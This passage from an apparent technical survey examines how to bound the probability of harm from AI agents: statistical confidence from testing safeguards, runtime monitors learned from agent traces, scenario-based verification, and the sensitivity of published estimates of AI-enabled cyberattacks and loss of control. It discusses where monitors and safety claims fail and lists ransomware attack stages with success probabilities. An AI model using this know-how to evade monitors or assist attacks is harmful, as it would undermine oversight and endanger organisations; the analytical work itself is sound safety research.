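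They next keep only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. How the probability is spread within each range is left open. Supporting the claim now takes 46,861 demands, about ten times as many as under the full uniform prior. The least favourable prior that fits these totals puts nearly all the probability on a failure rate of about 0.00024. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during testing, and a much lower one would be unlikely to cause a failure in the next 46 demands. Across the three claims and three sets of ranges they tried, this conservative approach required between 39,000 and 52,000 demands, while the uniform prior always required 4,602.

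The result is conservative only relative to what the assessor asserts. In the safeguard example, the tests do not check the initial 75%, which contributes a great deal to the final 98%. An assessor who asserts too little may be unable to support a claim after even one failure. For the 46-demand claim, this happens if the boundary of the middle range is above about 2.2 in 10,000 instead of at 1 in 10,000, and no amount of later success can then support the claim. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that these initial assertions strongly influence the result for extremely low failure rates, where testing alone is rarely feasible.

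### Correlated tests

The formulas above assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a model that has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that a test fails if the previous one did. Failures cluster if that chance is higher than the overall rate. Before testing, the assessor also states how confident they are that the tests are positively correlated in this way.

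In the most pessimistic case, the tests are perfectly correlated, so they either all succeed or all fail. A long run of successes is then no more informative than a single success. This could happen if the staged hazards were all easy, or if the program that scores the tests failed to detect misses.

The table applies their method to the safeguard, with the same initial 75% confidence. The last column adds a 1% initial probability that the tests are positively correlated.

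| Staged hazards without a miss | Confidence that *q* ≤ 0.01, independent tests | Confidence with a 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 87% |
| 300 | 98% | 96% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

If the tests might be unable to reveal misses, more successful testing eventually lowers confidence in the safeguard. Even a good safeguard with a miss rate of 0.001 would probably have missed something in 5,000 tests, so as a perfect record grows longer, it becomes more likely that the tests cannot reveal misses.

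A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on a failure rate. Salako and Zhao consider software that passes 100,000 tests without failure but cannot be completely free of faults. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.000047 if the tests are independent. The limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high, if the assessor gives a 0.35% initial probability to positive correlation between tests.

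Two things can prevent the collapse. The first is a credible chance that the system has no faults, since a fault-free system explains an endless run of successes as well as perfect correlation does. Assuming such a chance may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but hardly for a safeguard built on a language model. The second is a few failures, which rule out perfect correlation because perfectly correlated tests would all give the same result. Confidence can then grow towards certainty if enough successes follow, but each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed, especially if failures occur one after another.

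A developer could get some of this benefit deliberately by including staged hazards that the safeguard is known to miss. If the scoring program records these as misses, one of the pessimistic explanations becomes less likely. But these known misses should not count towards *q*, because the developer chose them knowing the safeguard would miss them.

### Markov models learned from an agent's traces

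In ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, Wang and colleagues learn the transition probabilities from traces, which are records of an agent's runs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions relevant to safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts the moves between states in the traces and computes, for each state, the probability that an agent in that state will stay safe.

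ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, because a transition that never occurs in the traces would otherwise get a probability of zero. This technique, called Laplace smoothing, makes rare events possible in the model but does not show how rare they are. In a state with 30 recorded visits and two possible next states, an unobserved transition gets a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, whether the true figure is 3% or one in a million.

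Wang and colleagues also give a PAC bound on the number of traces they would need to be 95% confident that the model's probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true probability.

| Application | Estimation method | Traces required | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot tasks | Laplace smoothing | 530 to 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Simulated driving | Plain counts | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

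So the published models do not have the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful with little data. In every driving scenario that led to a violation, the predicted probability of staying safe fell below the warning level beforehand.

This does not show that the probabilities are accurate. On runs that stayed safe, a warning level of 30% caused no false alarms, but a level of 50% caused them in 75% of cases, and a level of 70% in all of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strict warning levels and partly to estimation error. They call the probabilities well calibrated but report no test of calibration, such as checking whether about 30% of runs with a predicted risk of 30% end in a violation.

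Even with enough traces, an error of 0.1 is too large for estimating rare harms. If the model gave a 0.1% probability of harm, the true figure could be as high as 10.1%. The smallest requirement in the table, 185 traces, is also the number Hoeffding's inequality gives for a margin of 0.1, and the same formula gives over 7 million traces for a margin of 0.0005.

Smoothing makes the requirement much larger in the driving models, because the car stays in the same state over 99.9% of the time and some transitions have probabilities below 0.00001. Tiny errors in such probabilities can greatly change where the car ends up, as tiny changes in *d* do in the running example when *d* is close to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore use plain counts for driving, although these give a weaker guarantee and set the probability of any unobserved transition to zero. For example, if 30 traces contain no harm,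 plain counts give harm a probability of zero, while the exact interval extends to almost 10%.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes software that learns an MDP while the agent works. The software converts the agent's inputs and outputs into transitions between developer-defined states, updates the transition frequencies, and regularly recomputes the probabilities of success and failure. The paper demonstrates this with RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs. In its example, after forming a hypothesis about a bug, RepairAgent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%.

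AgentGuard puts no intervals around these frequencies. It also estimates the chance of success as the highest probability under any policy, which is right for an agent that always makes the best choice but too high for one that sometimes chooses badly. The learned frequencies of the agent's own choices would give a better estimate. Koohestani notes that the method cannot prove anything about paths the agent has not taken.

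In their review, Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitors like these give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### When the deployment differs from the data

An interval computed from test data describes the environment that produced the data. ProbGuard collects traces from a uniform distribution of inputs by default, but Wang and colleagues allow for a more realistic distribution if it is known. Salako and Zhao require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real use, which engineers call matching the operational profile.

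Suppose the agent in the running example meets hazards at a rate of 0.0001 per step in easy tasks and 0.0019 in hard ones. If the developer tests equal numbers of steps from each, the average is 0.001, as observed. But if 80% of the steps in deployment belong to hard tasks, the deployment rate is 0.00154. The interval estimated from 10,000 test steps (0.0005 to 0.0018) happens to include this value. With a million test steps, the interval would narrow to about 0.00094 to 0.00106 and exclude it, so more data from the wrong mix of tasks would make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

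Recording the type of each task would solve this problem, because the developer could then estimate a separate hazard rate for each type and combine the rates using the mix of tasks expected in deployment. Each rate would be based on fewer observations, however. Recording types also would not help with a type of task that never appeared in testing, for which the only justified interval is 0 to 1.

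The environment's probabilities can also drift after deployment begins. ProbGuard does not update its model during use. AgentGuard does, but a running frequency that includes all past data responds slowly to change. If the hazard rate triples from 0.001 to 0.003 after the first 10,000 steps, the next 1,000 steps will contain about 3 hazards, and the overall estimate will rise only to 13/11,000, or about 0.0012.

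Using only the latest 1,000 steps gives the correct estimate of 0.003, but those steps contain so few hazards that the exact 95% interval is 0.0006 to 0.0087. That interval still includes the original rate of 0.001, so the developer could not yet tell that the rate had changed.

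## Putting a probability distribution over environments

Worst-case bounds give an environment at the edge of the parameter ranges as much weight as one in the middle. An analyst who knows that some parameter values are more likely than others can make a more informative claim, such as "the risk is below 0.25% in 99 environments out of 100".

An uncertain parametric MDP is a parametric MDP with a probability distribution over its parameter values. Drawing one set of values from the distribution gives an ordinary MDP, which represents one environment. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drone that carries a package across a valley. The parameters describe how the wind affects the drone in different parts of the valley, and each day's weather is one draw from the distribution. The distribution can include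 correlations between parameters, such as a windy day being windy in most of the valley, which an interval MDP cannot include because its intervals vary independently.

For the drone, the distribution describes real variation, since the weather differs from day to day. An analyst can also use a distribution to express a belief about a single fixed value, as with the lognormal distributions in the sensitivity analysis. The claim "99% of environments are safe" could therefore mean that the drone can fly safely on 99% of days, or that the analyst is 99% sure that the one actual environment is safe. In the second case, drawing more samples from the distribution measures the analyst's belief more precisely but provides no new evidence about the environment.

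### A claim with two levels

Suppose the developer in the running example supplies the agent to many customers, and *p*, *q* and *d* differ between them. Each customer is then an environment with its own probability of harm. The developer could make a claim of this form: "With confidence 1 − β, at least a fraction 1 − ε of environments have a risk below λ."

Here λ limits the probability of harm within one environment, and ε limits the share of environments where that probability exceeds λ. The claim needs a confidence level because the developer examines only a sample of customers, which might be unusually safe.

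With ε and β both at 0.01, the developer can support the claim by picking 459 customers at random and finding that the risk is below λ for every one. If more than 1% of all customers had a risk of λ or higher, the chance that all 459 picks were below λ would be less than 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is 0.0099. The developer would therefore make the claim wrongly less than 1% of the time. With 458 customers, the figure would be 0.01002, slightly above the 0.01 that β allows.

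In general, the number of environments required is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln (1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Extra confidence is cheap, because raising it from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number to 917. Reducing the share of exceptions is expensive. Allowing 0.1% of environments to exceed the limit instead of 1% takes 4,603 samples.

The claim does not limit the risk to customers who are exceptions. If λ is 0.25% and the other 1% of customers are certain to suffer harm, the average risk across all customers is about 1.25%, five times λ. For very rare harms, the developer therefore needs a small ε as well as a small λ.

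### The scenario approach

A developer may not have a particular limit in mind before sampling. The scenario approach is a method from optimisation theory that derives the limit from the samples. Badings and colleagues apply it to Markov models as follows:

1. Draw *N* sets of parameter values independently from the distribution. The analyst does not need a formula for the distribution, only a way to sample from it.
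2. Insert each set into the parametric model, and compute the probability of harm in the resulting environment with a program such as Storm.
3. Find the smallest λ that no sampled environment exceeds, which is simply the highest of the computed probabilities. In the language of optimisation, this step replaces an infinite number of constraints, one for each possible environment, with *N* of them.
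4. Conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that at least a fraction β^(1/*N*) of all environments have a risk of at most λ.

The last step works because the highest of *N* samples can be below the 99th percentile only if every sample is, and the chance of that is at most 0.99ᴺ. Setting this bound to 0.01 and rounding up gives 459 samples again.

The number of samples the scenario approach requires does not depend on the number of states or parameters. Parameter lifting has a practical limit of about 15 parameters. The drone model has 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, yet analysing 5,000 sampled weather conditions took less than ten minutes. The scenario approach can handle such a model because it makes a weaker claim, which leaves out a small share of environments without identifying them, whereas lifting covers every value in a region.

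If the developer fixes λ in advance and some samples exceed it, they can still estimate the share of environments that meet the limit. If 20 of 100 sampled environments break the limit, a theorem by Badings and colleagues guarantees with 90% confidence that at least 65% of all environments meet it. This bound is looser than necessary. With λ fixed, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, so the exact binomial interval applies and gives a lower bound of about 74%.

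### Whether the policy can adapt

In the drone study, the operators see the day's weather before the flight and can choose a different route for each kind of weather. The claim is therefore that on a given share of days, some policy reaches the target safely with probability at least 90%, though the policy may differ from day to day.

The difference can be large. Suppose a valley has two routes, and the wind makes the eastern one dangerous on half of all days and the western one on the other half. A drone that can adapt has a safe route every day, while a drone with a fixed route is safe on only half of them.

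The appropriate claim depends on what the agent can observe before it acts. An AI agent starting work for a new customer may not know how often the safeguard misses hazards in that customer's environment, so a claim based on the agent choosing the best policy for that customer is too optimistic. An agent might learn about its environment as it works, but it would face some risk in the meantime.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) studies a single policy that has to work in every environment. In its version of the drone problem, such a policy may take a longer route with fewer obstacles, even on calm days when the short route would be safe. Finding the best memoryless policy of this kind is NP-hard, even with only two environments that are both fully known.

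They also drop the assumption that the analyst can calculate the exact risk in each sampled environment. Instead, they learn an interval MDP from many observed runs in each environment, which gives a bound on the policy's performance there. They use 300 environments to find a policy and another 300 to test it. Testing in separate environments matters because a policy may perform unusually well in the ones used to find it.

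For the drone, the method guarantees with 99% confidence that the policy has at least a 71% chance of completing its mission in at least 97.3% of environments. That last figure would rise to 98.5% if performance in each of the 300 test environments were known exactly rather than estimated from data. The policy's chance of success actually fell below 71% in only about 0.3% of environments, much less than the 2.7% the guarantee allows.

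The analyst can also ignore the worst few test environments when setting the performance level. This can raise the guaranteed performance, but it weakens the claim about how many environments reach it. In the same experiment, discarding the worst five increased the share of environments that may fall below that level from 2.7% to 5.2%, and discarding ten increased it to 7.5%.

Schnitzer and colleagues used up to a million simulated runs of each environment. If an AI developer's 100 recorded deployments all come from one customer, the developer has sampled only one environment.

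### Searching for environments that break a requirement

Random sampling can also help a tester find failures. In *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) consider a system with several requirements, such as limits on its failure rate and delays. They study how many random environments a tester must try to find a violation of each requirement that the system fails to meet in some environments.

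The method starts by approximating how each requirement's value depends on the parameters. It builds on *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023), in which Liu, Turrini and colleagues fit a simple polynomial to values computed at sampled points, because the exact formula can be too long to use. The fit comes with a margin of error, and the guarantee is that the polynomial stays within this margin for all but a fraction ε of parameter values, with confidence 1 − η. The number of samples must be at least

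$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + m + 1\right)$$

where *m* is the number of coefficients in the polynomial. A quadratic in two parameters has six coefficients, so with ε and η at 0.01 the bound is 2,322 samples. This is about five times the 459 needed for a single limit, since the analyst is now estimating the shape of a whole function.

Chi and colleagues then mark every parameter value at which the polynomial, allowing for the margin, might violate the requirement. Checking whether a random environment falls in a marked region takes little computation, and a tester can run the exact analysis only if it does. If a fraction *r* of environments lead to a confirmed violation of a requirement, the chance that *k* random tests all miss it is (1 − *r*)ᵏ. Adding these chances over all the requirements gives the expected number of violations still undiscovered. The sum is correct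 even when one environment violates several requirements.

The experiments covered ten families of models, including network protocols, a contract-signing protocol and circuits with unreliable gates. Each family had between two and five requirements, 28 in total. The testers needed between 9 and 13 random environments per family to reduce the expected number of undiscovered violations to 0.1. In repeated trials with ten tests each, the average number of undiscovered violations was always below the calculated bound.

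These budgets are small because every requirement failed in at least about a quarter of environments. If a requirement failed in only one environment in a thousand, a tester would need about 2,300 random tests for a 90% chance of finding a violation.

The sample bound above also does not cover the experiments, because Chi and colleagues changed the fitting procedure to avoid overfitting. They instead checked the marked regions against 256 new samples. For 27 of the 28 requirements, no violation fell outside the marked region, which supports an upper limit of 3.1% on the share of environments with a missed violation. The limit for the remaining requirement is 4.1%.

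All of these figures depend on the assumption that every parameter value within the chosen ranges is equally likely. Chi and colleagues state that they assumed this uniform distribution and did not measure it in real deployments. If real environments were concentrated in a part of the range where violations are rare, ten tests drawn from them could easily reveal no violations.

### Means, quantiles and whole distributions

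After computing a distribution of risks, the developer has to decide how to report it. The table gives several summaries for the running example, with *d* fixed at 0.01. It uses the two pairs of distributions from the sensitivity analysis, which here describe how *p* and *q* vary between customers.

| Summary of the probability of harm | Lognormal distributions | Flat distributions |
|---|---|---|
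| Mean | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Median | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| 95th percentile | 0.29% | 0.36% |
| 99th percentile | 0.53% | 0.41% |
| Share of customers above 0.25% | 7% | 26% |

The mean is the right number for predicting total harms across all customers. It is also the probability of harm for a deployment at a randomly chosen customer. But it does not show who bears the risk. A mean of 0.1% could describe a 0.1% risk for everyone, or a 1% risk for a tenth of customers and none for the rest.

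A quantile, such as the 95th percentile, would reveal the second situation, but it can miss a danger that affects fewer people. If one customer in 200 faces a 20% risk and the others face none, even the 99th percentile is zero, although the mean is 0.1%. The whole distribution shows both problems, and reporting the mean with one or two high quantiles shows most such problems.

Averaging the parameters before using the formula causes a different error. Suppose *d* is 0.019 for half of the customers and 0.001 for the other half, with *p* and *q* at their estimates. The average *d* is 0.01, which again gives a risk of 0.1%. The actual risks are 0.05% for customers with short deployments and 0.99% for those with long ones, so the average risk is 0.52%. Using the average *d* gives a result that is too low by a factor of five because the risk rises much more when *d* falls than it drops when *d*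 rises by the same amount.

### When two safeguards share an unknown

The same error can make a backup safeguard look better than it is. Suppose the developer adds a second safeguard, so that harm occurs only if both miss a hazard. Both use the same language model, so they have the same unknown failure rate. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that this model has a flaw, in which case each safeguard misses 10% of hazards. Otherwise, neither ever misses a hazard. Given the failure rate, their misses are independent.

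The mean failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, which matches the original estimate of *q*. Both safeguards can fail only if the flaw exists, so the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. This is ten times the 0.0001 obtained by squaring the mean failure rate.

In general, the average of the squared rate equals the square of the average rate plus the variance:

$$\mathrm{E}[q^2] = (\mathrm{E}[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

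The variance here is 0.0009, so most of the risk of a double failure comes from not knowing the rate. Squaring the mean would be correct if the two safeguards had separate unknown rates and the developer could infer nothing about one rate from the other.

Nuclear risk analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, which Apostolakis and Kaplan described in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). In a nuclear plant, it arises when analysts estimate the failure rates of several identical valves from the same data, so an error in the estimate affects all of them. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) includes this correlation in the step where analysts compute a plant's risk figures. It is the NRC's guide NUREG-1855 on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs).

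A shared unknown also affects how harms cluster. If a developer runs 1,000 deployments with a single safeguard that has the same 10% chance of a flaw, the expected number of harms is about one. If the risk were known to be 0.1% in every deployment, the chance of no harm would be 37%. With the shared unknown, the chance of no harm is about 90%, and there is a 10% chance of a flaw that causes about ten harms. A developer who reports only the mean would give the same figure in both cases.

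### Bounds for AI agents without assuming independence

The safeguard calculation was possible because the developer could describe how the failures were related. Often nobody knows how failures are related. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* considers every joint distribution that fits the known individual probabilities and finds the one with the highest risk.

In its main example, an agent redacts one file, combines the result with a second file and sends the combined file to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, and the second has a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that the first file is still sensitive after redaction is 9%, and the chance that the combined file is sensitive is 27.2%.

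The worst case is 30%. It occurs if the tool fails only on files that contain sensitive data, so that the redacted file is sensitive 10% of the time, and if the redacted file and the second file are never both sensitive. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop the agent in this case, but one that assumed independence would let it continue.

The gap can be much wider when harm requires several failures together, as in the earlier example of two detectors that might miss the same leaks.

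An exact search over joint distributions needs a separate unknown for every combination of events, and 20 events have over a million combinations. The software therefore tracks only the probability of each event and of each pair of events. This simplification can make the computed bound higher than the true worst case but never lower. The calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average on two sets of recorded agent tasks.

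*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* compares this method with random simulation that assumes independence. On tasks made of shell commands, the simulation detected 60% to 70% of the cases in which the worst-case risk exceeded the limit, depending on the limit. The method detected all of them. The independence assumption explains only part of this gap, because the simulation also drew each error rate at random from its range, while the worst case used the highest rate. When the simulation used the highest rates too, it detected 83% to 96% of the cases.

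Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If two files tend to be sensitive together, the chance that at least one is sensitive is lower than if they were independent. In a test where all the input files were positively correlated, only 61% of the actions that the simulation blocked at a 20% limit actually exceeded it, compared with 98% for the new method, which used the information about correlation. The direction of the error depends on whether harm requires several failures together or just one.

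These results measure agreement with a calculated worst case, not success at preventing real leaks. The researchers randomly generated the error rates for the agent tasks and left out the more complex tasks because the exact worst case was too hard to compute. The bound can also approach 100% over a long run that combines many files, even if each probability is small. A monitor would then have to block nearly everything or get more information about how the errors are related.

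### When the distribution is itself uncertain

One objection to all these methods is that the developer may know the distribution over environments no better than the parameters. This matters because the results depend on which distribution the developer chooses. In the table of summaries, changing from lognormal to flat distributions raises the share of customers above the 0.25% limit from 7% to 26%.

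The drone study shows the same sensitivity. With every wind direction equally likely, Badings and colleagues could guarantee that the drone meets its requirement on at least 90.6% of days. When they made wind towards the north twice as likely as wind in other directions, the guarantee fell to 77.0%. The drone, the valley and the 99.99% confidence level were the same in both cases.

The scenario approach avoids part of the problem because it does not require a formula for the distribution, but it still requires samples from the right distribution. If the 459 customers all volunteered for a trial, they may be more careful than later customers, and the 99% figure would apply only to customers like them.

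One reply is to use a set of distributions, as conservative Bayesian inference does, and report the range of results. For the two safeguards with a shared failure rate, suppose the developer knows only that the mean rate is 0.01. The probability of a double failure could be anywhere from 0.0001, if the rate is certainly 0.01, to 0.01, if there is a 1% chance that both safeguards always fail. If the developer can also show that the rate is never above 0.1, the worst case drops to 0.001, which is the earlier example with a 10% chance of a flaw.

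Analysts can also leave the dependence between inputs unspecified. A report by Tucker, Ginzburg, Oberkampf and others reviews ways to do this in probability bounds analysis, which puts upper and lower limits on a whole distribution. The method for AI agents applies a similar idea to individual events.

Two-level claims can also allow for a changed distribution. Suppose no kind of customer is more than twice as common in deployment as in the developer's sample. The share of customers above λ can then at most double, so a claim about 99% of environments becomes a claim about 98%. The developer has to justify the factor of two, and several small changes can combine to exceed it. In the drone model, doubling the likelihood of one wind direction in each part of the valley can make some valley-wide weather patterns many times more likely.

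A set of distributions therefore reduces the number of assumptions but does not remove them all. If the set includes every distribution over the parameter ranges, the highest possible mean risk equals the worst-case bound, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst environment. To get a lower figure, the developer needs evidence about how common the dangerous environments are.

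## How far published AI risk estimates move when their inputs change

People who estimate the risk of AI misuse or loss of control rarely have data on how common dangerous environments are. They usually ask experts for the missing numbers, and many published estimates multiply the experts' answers.

Errors compound when estimates are multiplied. Suppose a risk is the product of ten factors, and the true value of each is 20% above its estimate. The true risk is then about 6.2 times the estimated risk (1.2¹⁰). If each estimate is instead 20% below the true value, each true value is 25% above its estimate, and the true risk is about 9.3 times the estimated risk (1.25¹⁰).

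Errors in different directions partly cancel. If the ten errors are independent and typically about 20%, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. It can be wrong by much more if the errors have a common cause, such as a group of experts who all underestimate what AI can do.

### A product of nine attack steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, models the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, the researchers multiply the number of attacking groups, the attacks per group per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They do this for attackers without AI help, attackers using the best AI of autumn 2025, and attackers whose AI can solve the hardest tasks the researchers selected from two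 hacking benchmarks.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. The table gives the estimates without AI for one scenario, in which about ten criminals break into a small or medium-sized company, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

| Step | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
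| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives 6.4%. The low values give 0.11% and the high values give 43%, almost 400 times as much. The 90% range for the product is narrower because the nine steps are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. In the simulation for the AI of autumn 2025, that range was 0.44% to 15%, a factor of 34.

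Multiplying the most likely value of each step can also give a misleading central estimate. In the same simulation, those values multiplied to 11%, but the most likely value of the product was 1.6%. Several steps have a long tail of low values, and a low value at any one step makes the product low.

The researchers estimate the full risk without AI at $102 million a year by multiplying 10 groups, 200 attacks per group, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage. Some of these factors are themselves products. To get the 10 groups, the researchers start with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware providers and multiply by the estimated shares that have the right size and skill, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. Lower and higher estimates of these shares give a range of 1 to 40 groups.

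The number of attacks per group is almost as uncertain. An estimate based on the group's working time gives 150 a year, one based on past attacks gives 350, and one based on how often the group needs a success to stay motivated gives 400. The researchers chose 200. Using 350 instead would raise the estimated damage to about $179 million.

In the estimate of 350, the number of attempts also depends on the assumed success rate. Public records mostly cover successful attacks, so the researchers divided three or four successes per criminal per year by an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the same records would imply twice as many attempts, and the product of the two factors would not change. The records therefore constrain the number of successes more than either factor, and varying the factors independently exaggerates the uncertainty.

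Other connections between inputs can make the product too small. Murray and colleagues, who describe the method behind the cyber models, note that they do not model how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and the number of groups is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The average product is 0.6 if the two are independent, but 0.8, a third higher, if 15 groups attack whenever the chance is 10% and 5 attack whenever it is 2%.

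### Turning expert opinions into a distribution

The figures above describe attacks without AI. Nobody has data linking a benchmark score to factors such as the number of ransomware groups, so the researchers asked experts how AI would change each factor. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked only on the ransomware scenario above.

The experts considered ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each level, the researchers described the hardest benchmark task that the AI could solve and asked what value the factor would have if attackers had full access to that AI. The process had four stages:

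1. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them.
2. The experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters, then revised their answers privately.
3. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer.
4. A program picked an expert at random, drew one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and computed the risk. It repeated this many times, which is known as Monte Carlo sampling.

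Drawing all the values from one expert matters because someone who expects AI to help with one part of an attack may expect it to help with the others too. Mixing answers from different experts would let high and low opinions cancel, making the final range too narrow.

The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities affect others. Each quantity's probability distribution depends on the quantities whose arrows point to it. In this network, the AI's benchmark results affect the number of groups, the number of attacks, the probabilities of individual steps and the damage.

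Some experts' ranges were more trustworthy than others. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. The researchers measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert also gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the value without AI.

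Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes in a model. They changed three of its twelve probabilities, wrote false justifications for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three changes. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three deliberate errors. It also covered only estimates without AI, which experts can compare with past attacks.

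For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five invented profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and asked for the same kinds of estimates. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

### What the cyber estimates depend on

The simulated experts also worked on the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

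Such a gap can arise because errors multiply. AI affected five of the probabilities in the earlier table, and if all five were 6% too low, their product would be 27% too low. If two quantities were 70% too low, the product would be too low by a factor of 11. Estimates that agree closely on the probabilities can therefore still differ widely in the total.

The simulated experts' own uncertainty was also large. The table shows their estimates of yearly damage in the ransomware scenario.

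| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 95th divided by 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of autumn 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion | 199 |
| Solves the hardest selected tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion | 96 |

In almost all of the nine scenarios, the researchers found that the spread of the estimates grows as AI becomes more capable. In the table, the spread grows in dollars, but the ratio between the high and low estimates halves. The human experts' distributions did develop heavier tails at higher capability, meaning that extreme values became more likely relative to the middle. The simulated experts' distributions showed no such pattern, so an analyst who relied on them could miss growing uncertainty about AI systems that nobody has seen yet.

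The researchers used Borgonovo's delta to measure how much each input contributed to the uncertainty. The number of groups, attacks per group, chance of success and damage contributed similar amounts, and none of them accounted for most of the uncertainty in any scenario. Better data on one factor would therefore still leave a wide range of estimates. In the running example, by contrast, most of the uncertainty came from the safeguard's miss rate.

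Even the direction of a result can depend on how the analyst represents uncertainty. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of autumn 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for the possibility that unreliable AI tools hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those used for attacks without AI, which alone can lower an average.

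Suppose the number of groups without AI is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40. To get the mean of the researchers' distribution for quantities, we add the lower limit, the upper limit and four times the most likely value, then divide by six, which gives 13.5. If an expert thinks AI makes no difference, and so keeps 10 as the most likely value, but gives limits of 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. If three factors changed in the same way, the estimated risk would fall by almost 60%, even though no best guess had changed.

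All three possible sources of sensitivity affect the cyber estimates. Scarce data limit the estimates without AI, expert judgement determines the effect of AI, and the form of the model determines how the two combine. Only the estimates without AI can be checked against other records. In the ransomware scenario, they imply about $21 million a year in ransom payments. Scaling up from the scenario's roughly 100 criminals to an assumed 3,000 worldwide gives about $600 million, compared with a reported total of $813 million in 2024.

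The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers in decisions. They think comparisons are more reliable, which makes sense when the options being compared share an uncertain factor. If AI doubles the number of attacks and changes nothing else, it doubles the total damage whether each attack does $0.3 million or $1.5 million of harm.

Human and simulated experts agree that more capable AI raises the risk of ransomware against smaller companies. Comparisons between the nine scenarios are less reliable. The simulated experts gave lower estimates than humans for quantities but not for probabilities. If they do this in every scenario, they understate the effect of AI most in scenarios where AI mainly increases the number of attackers. This error would not cancel out when scenarios are compared, and it could change which one appears to need attention first.

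Murray and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. They also expect AI that solves the harder benchmark to increase ransomware attacks enough for security firms to notice. If firms saw no increase, that would count against the model, although improving defences could also explain this.

### How much delay buys enough safety?

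Unlike a cyberattack, a permanent loss of human control over AI has no precedent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assigns this event a hazard, which is the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard over time gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and 50% to half as much.

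The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has proposed ways to slow it. In the group's example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

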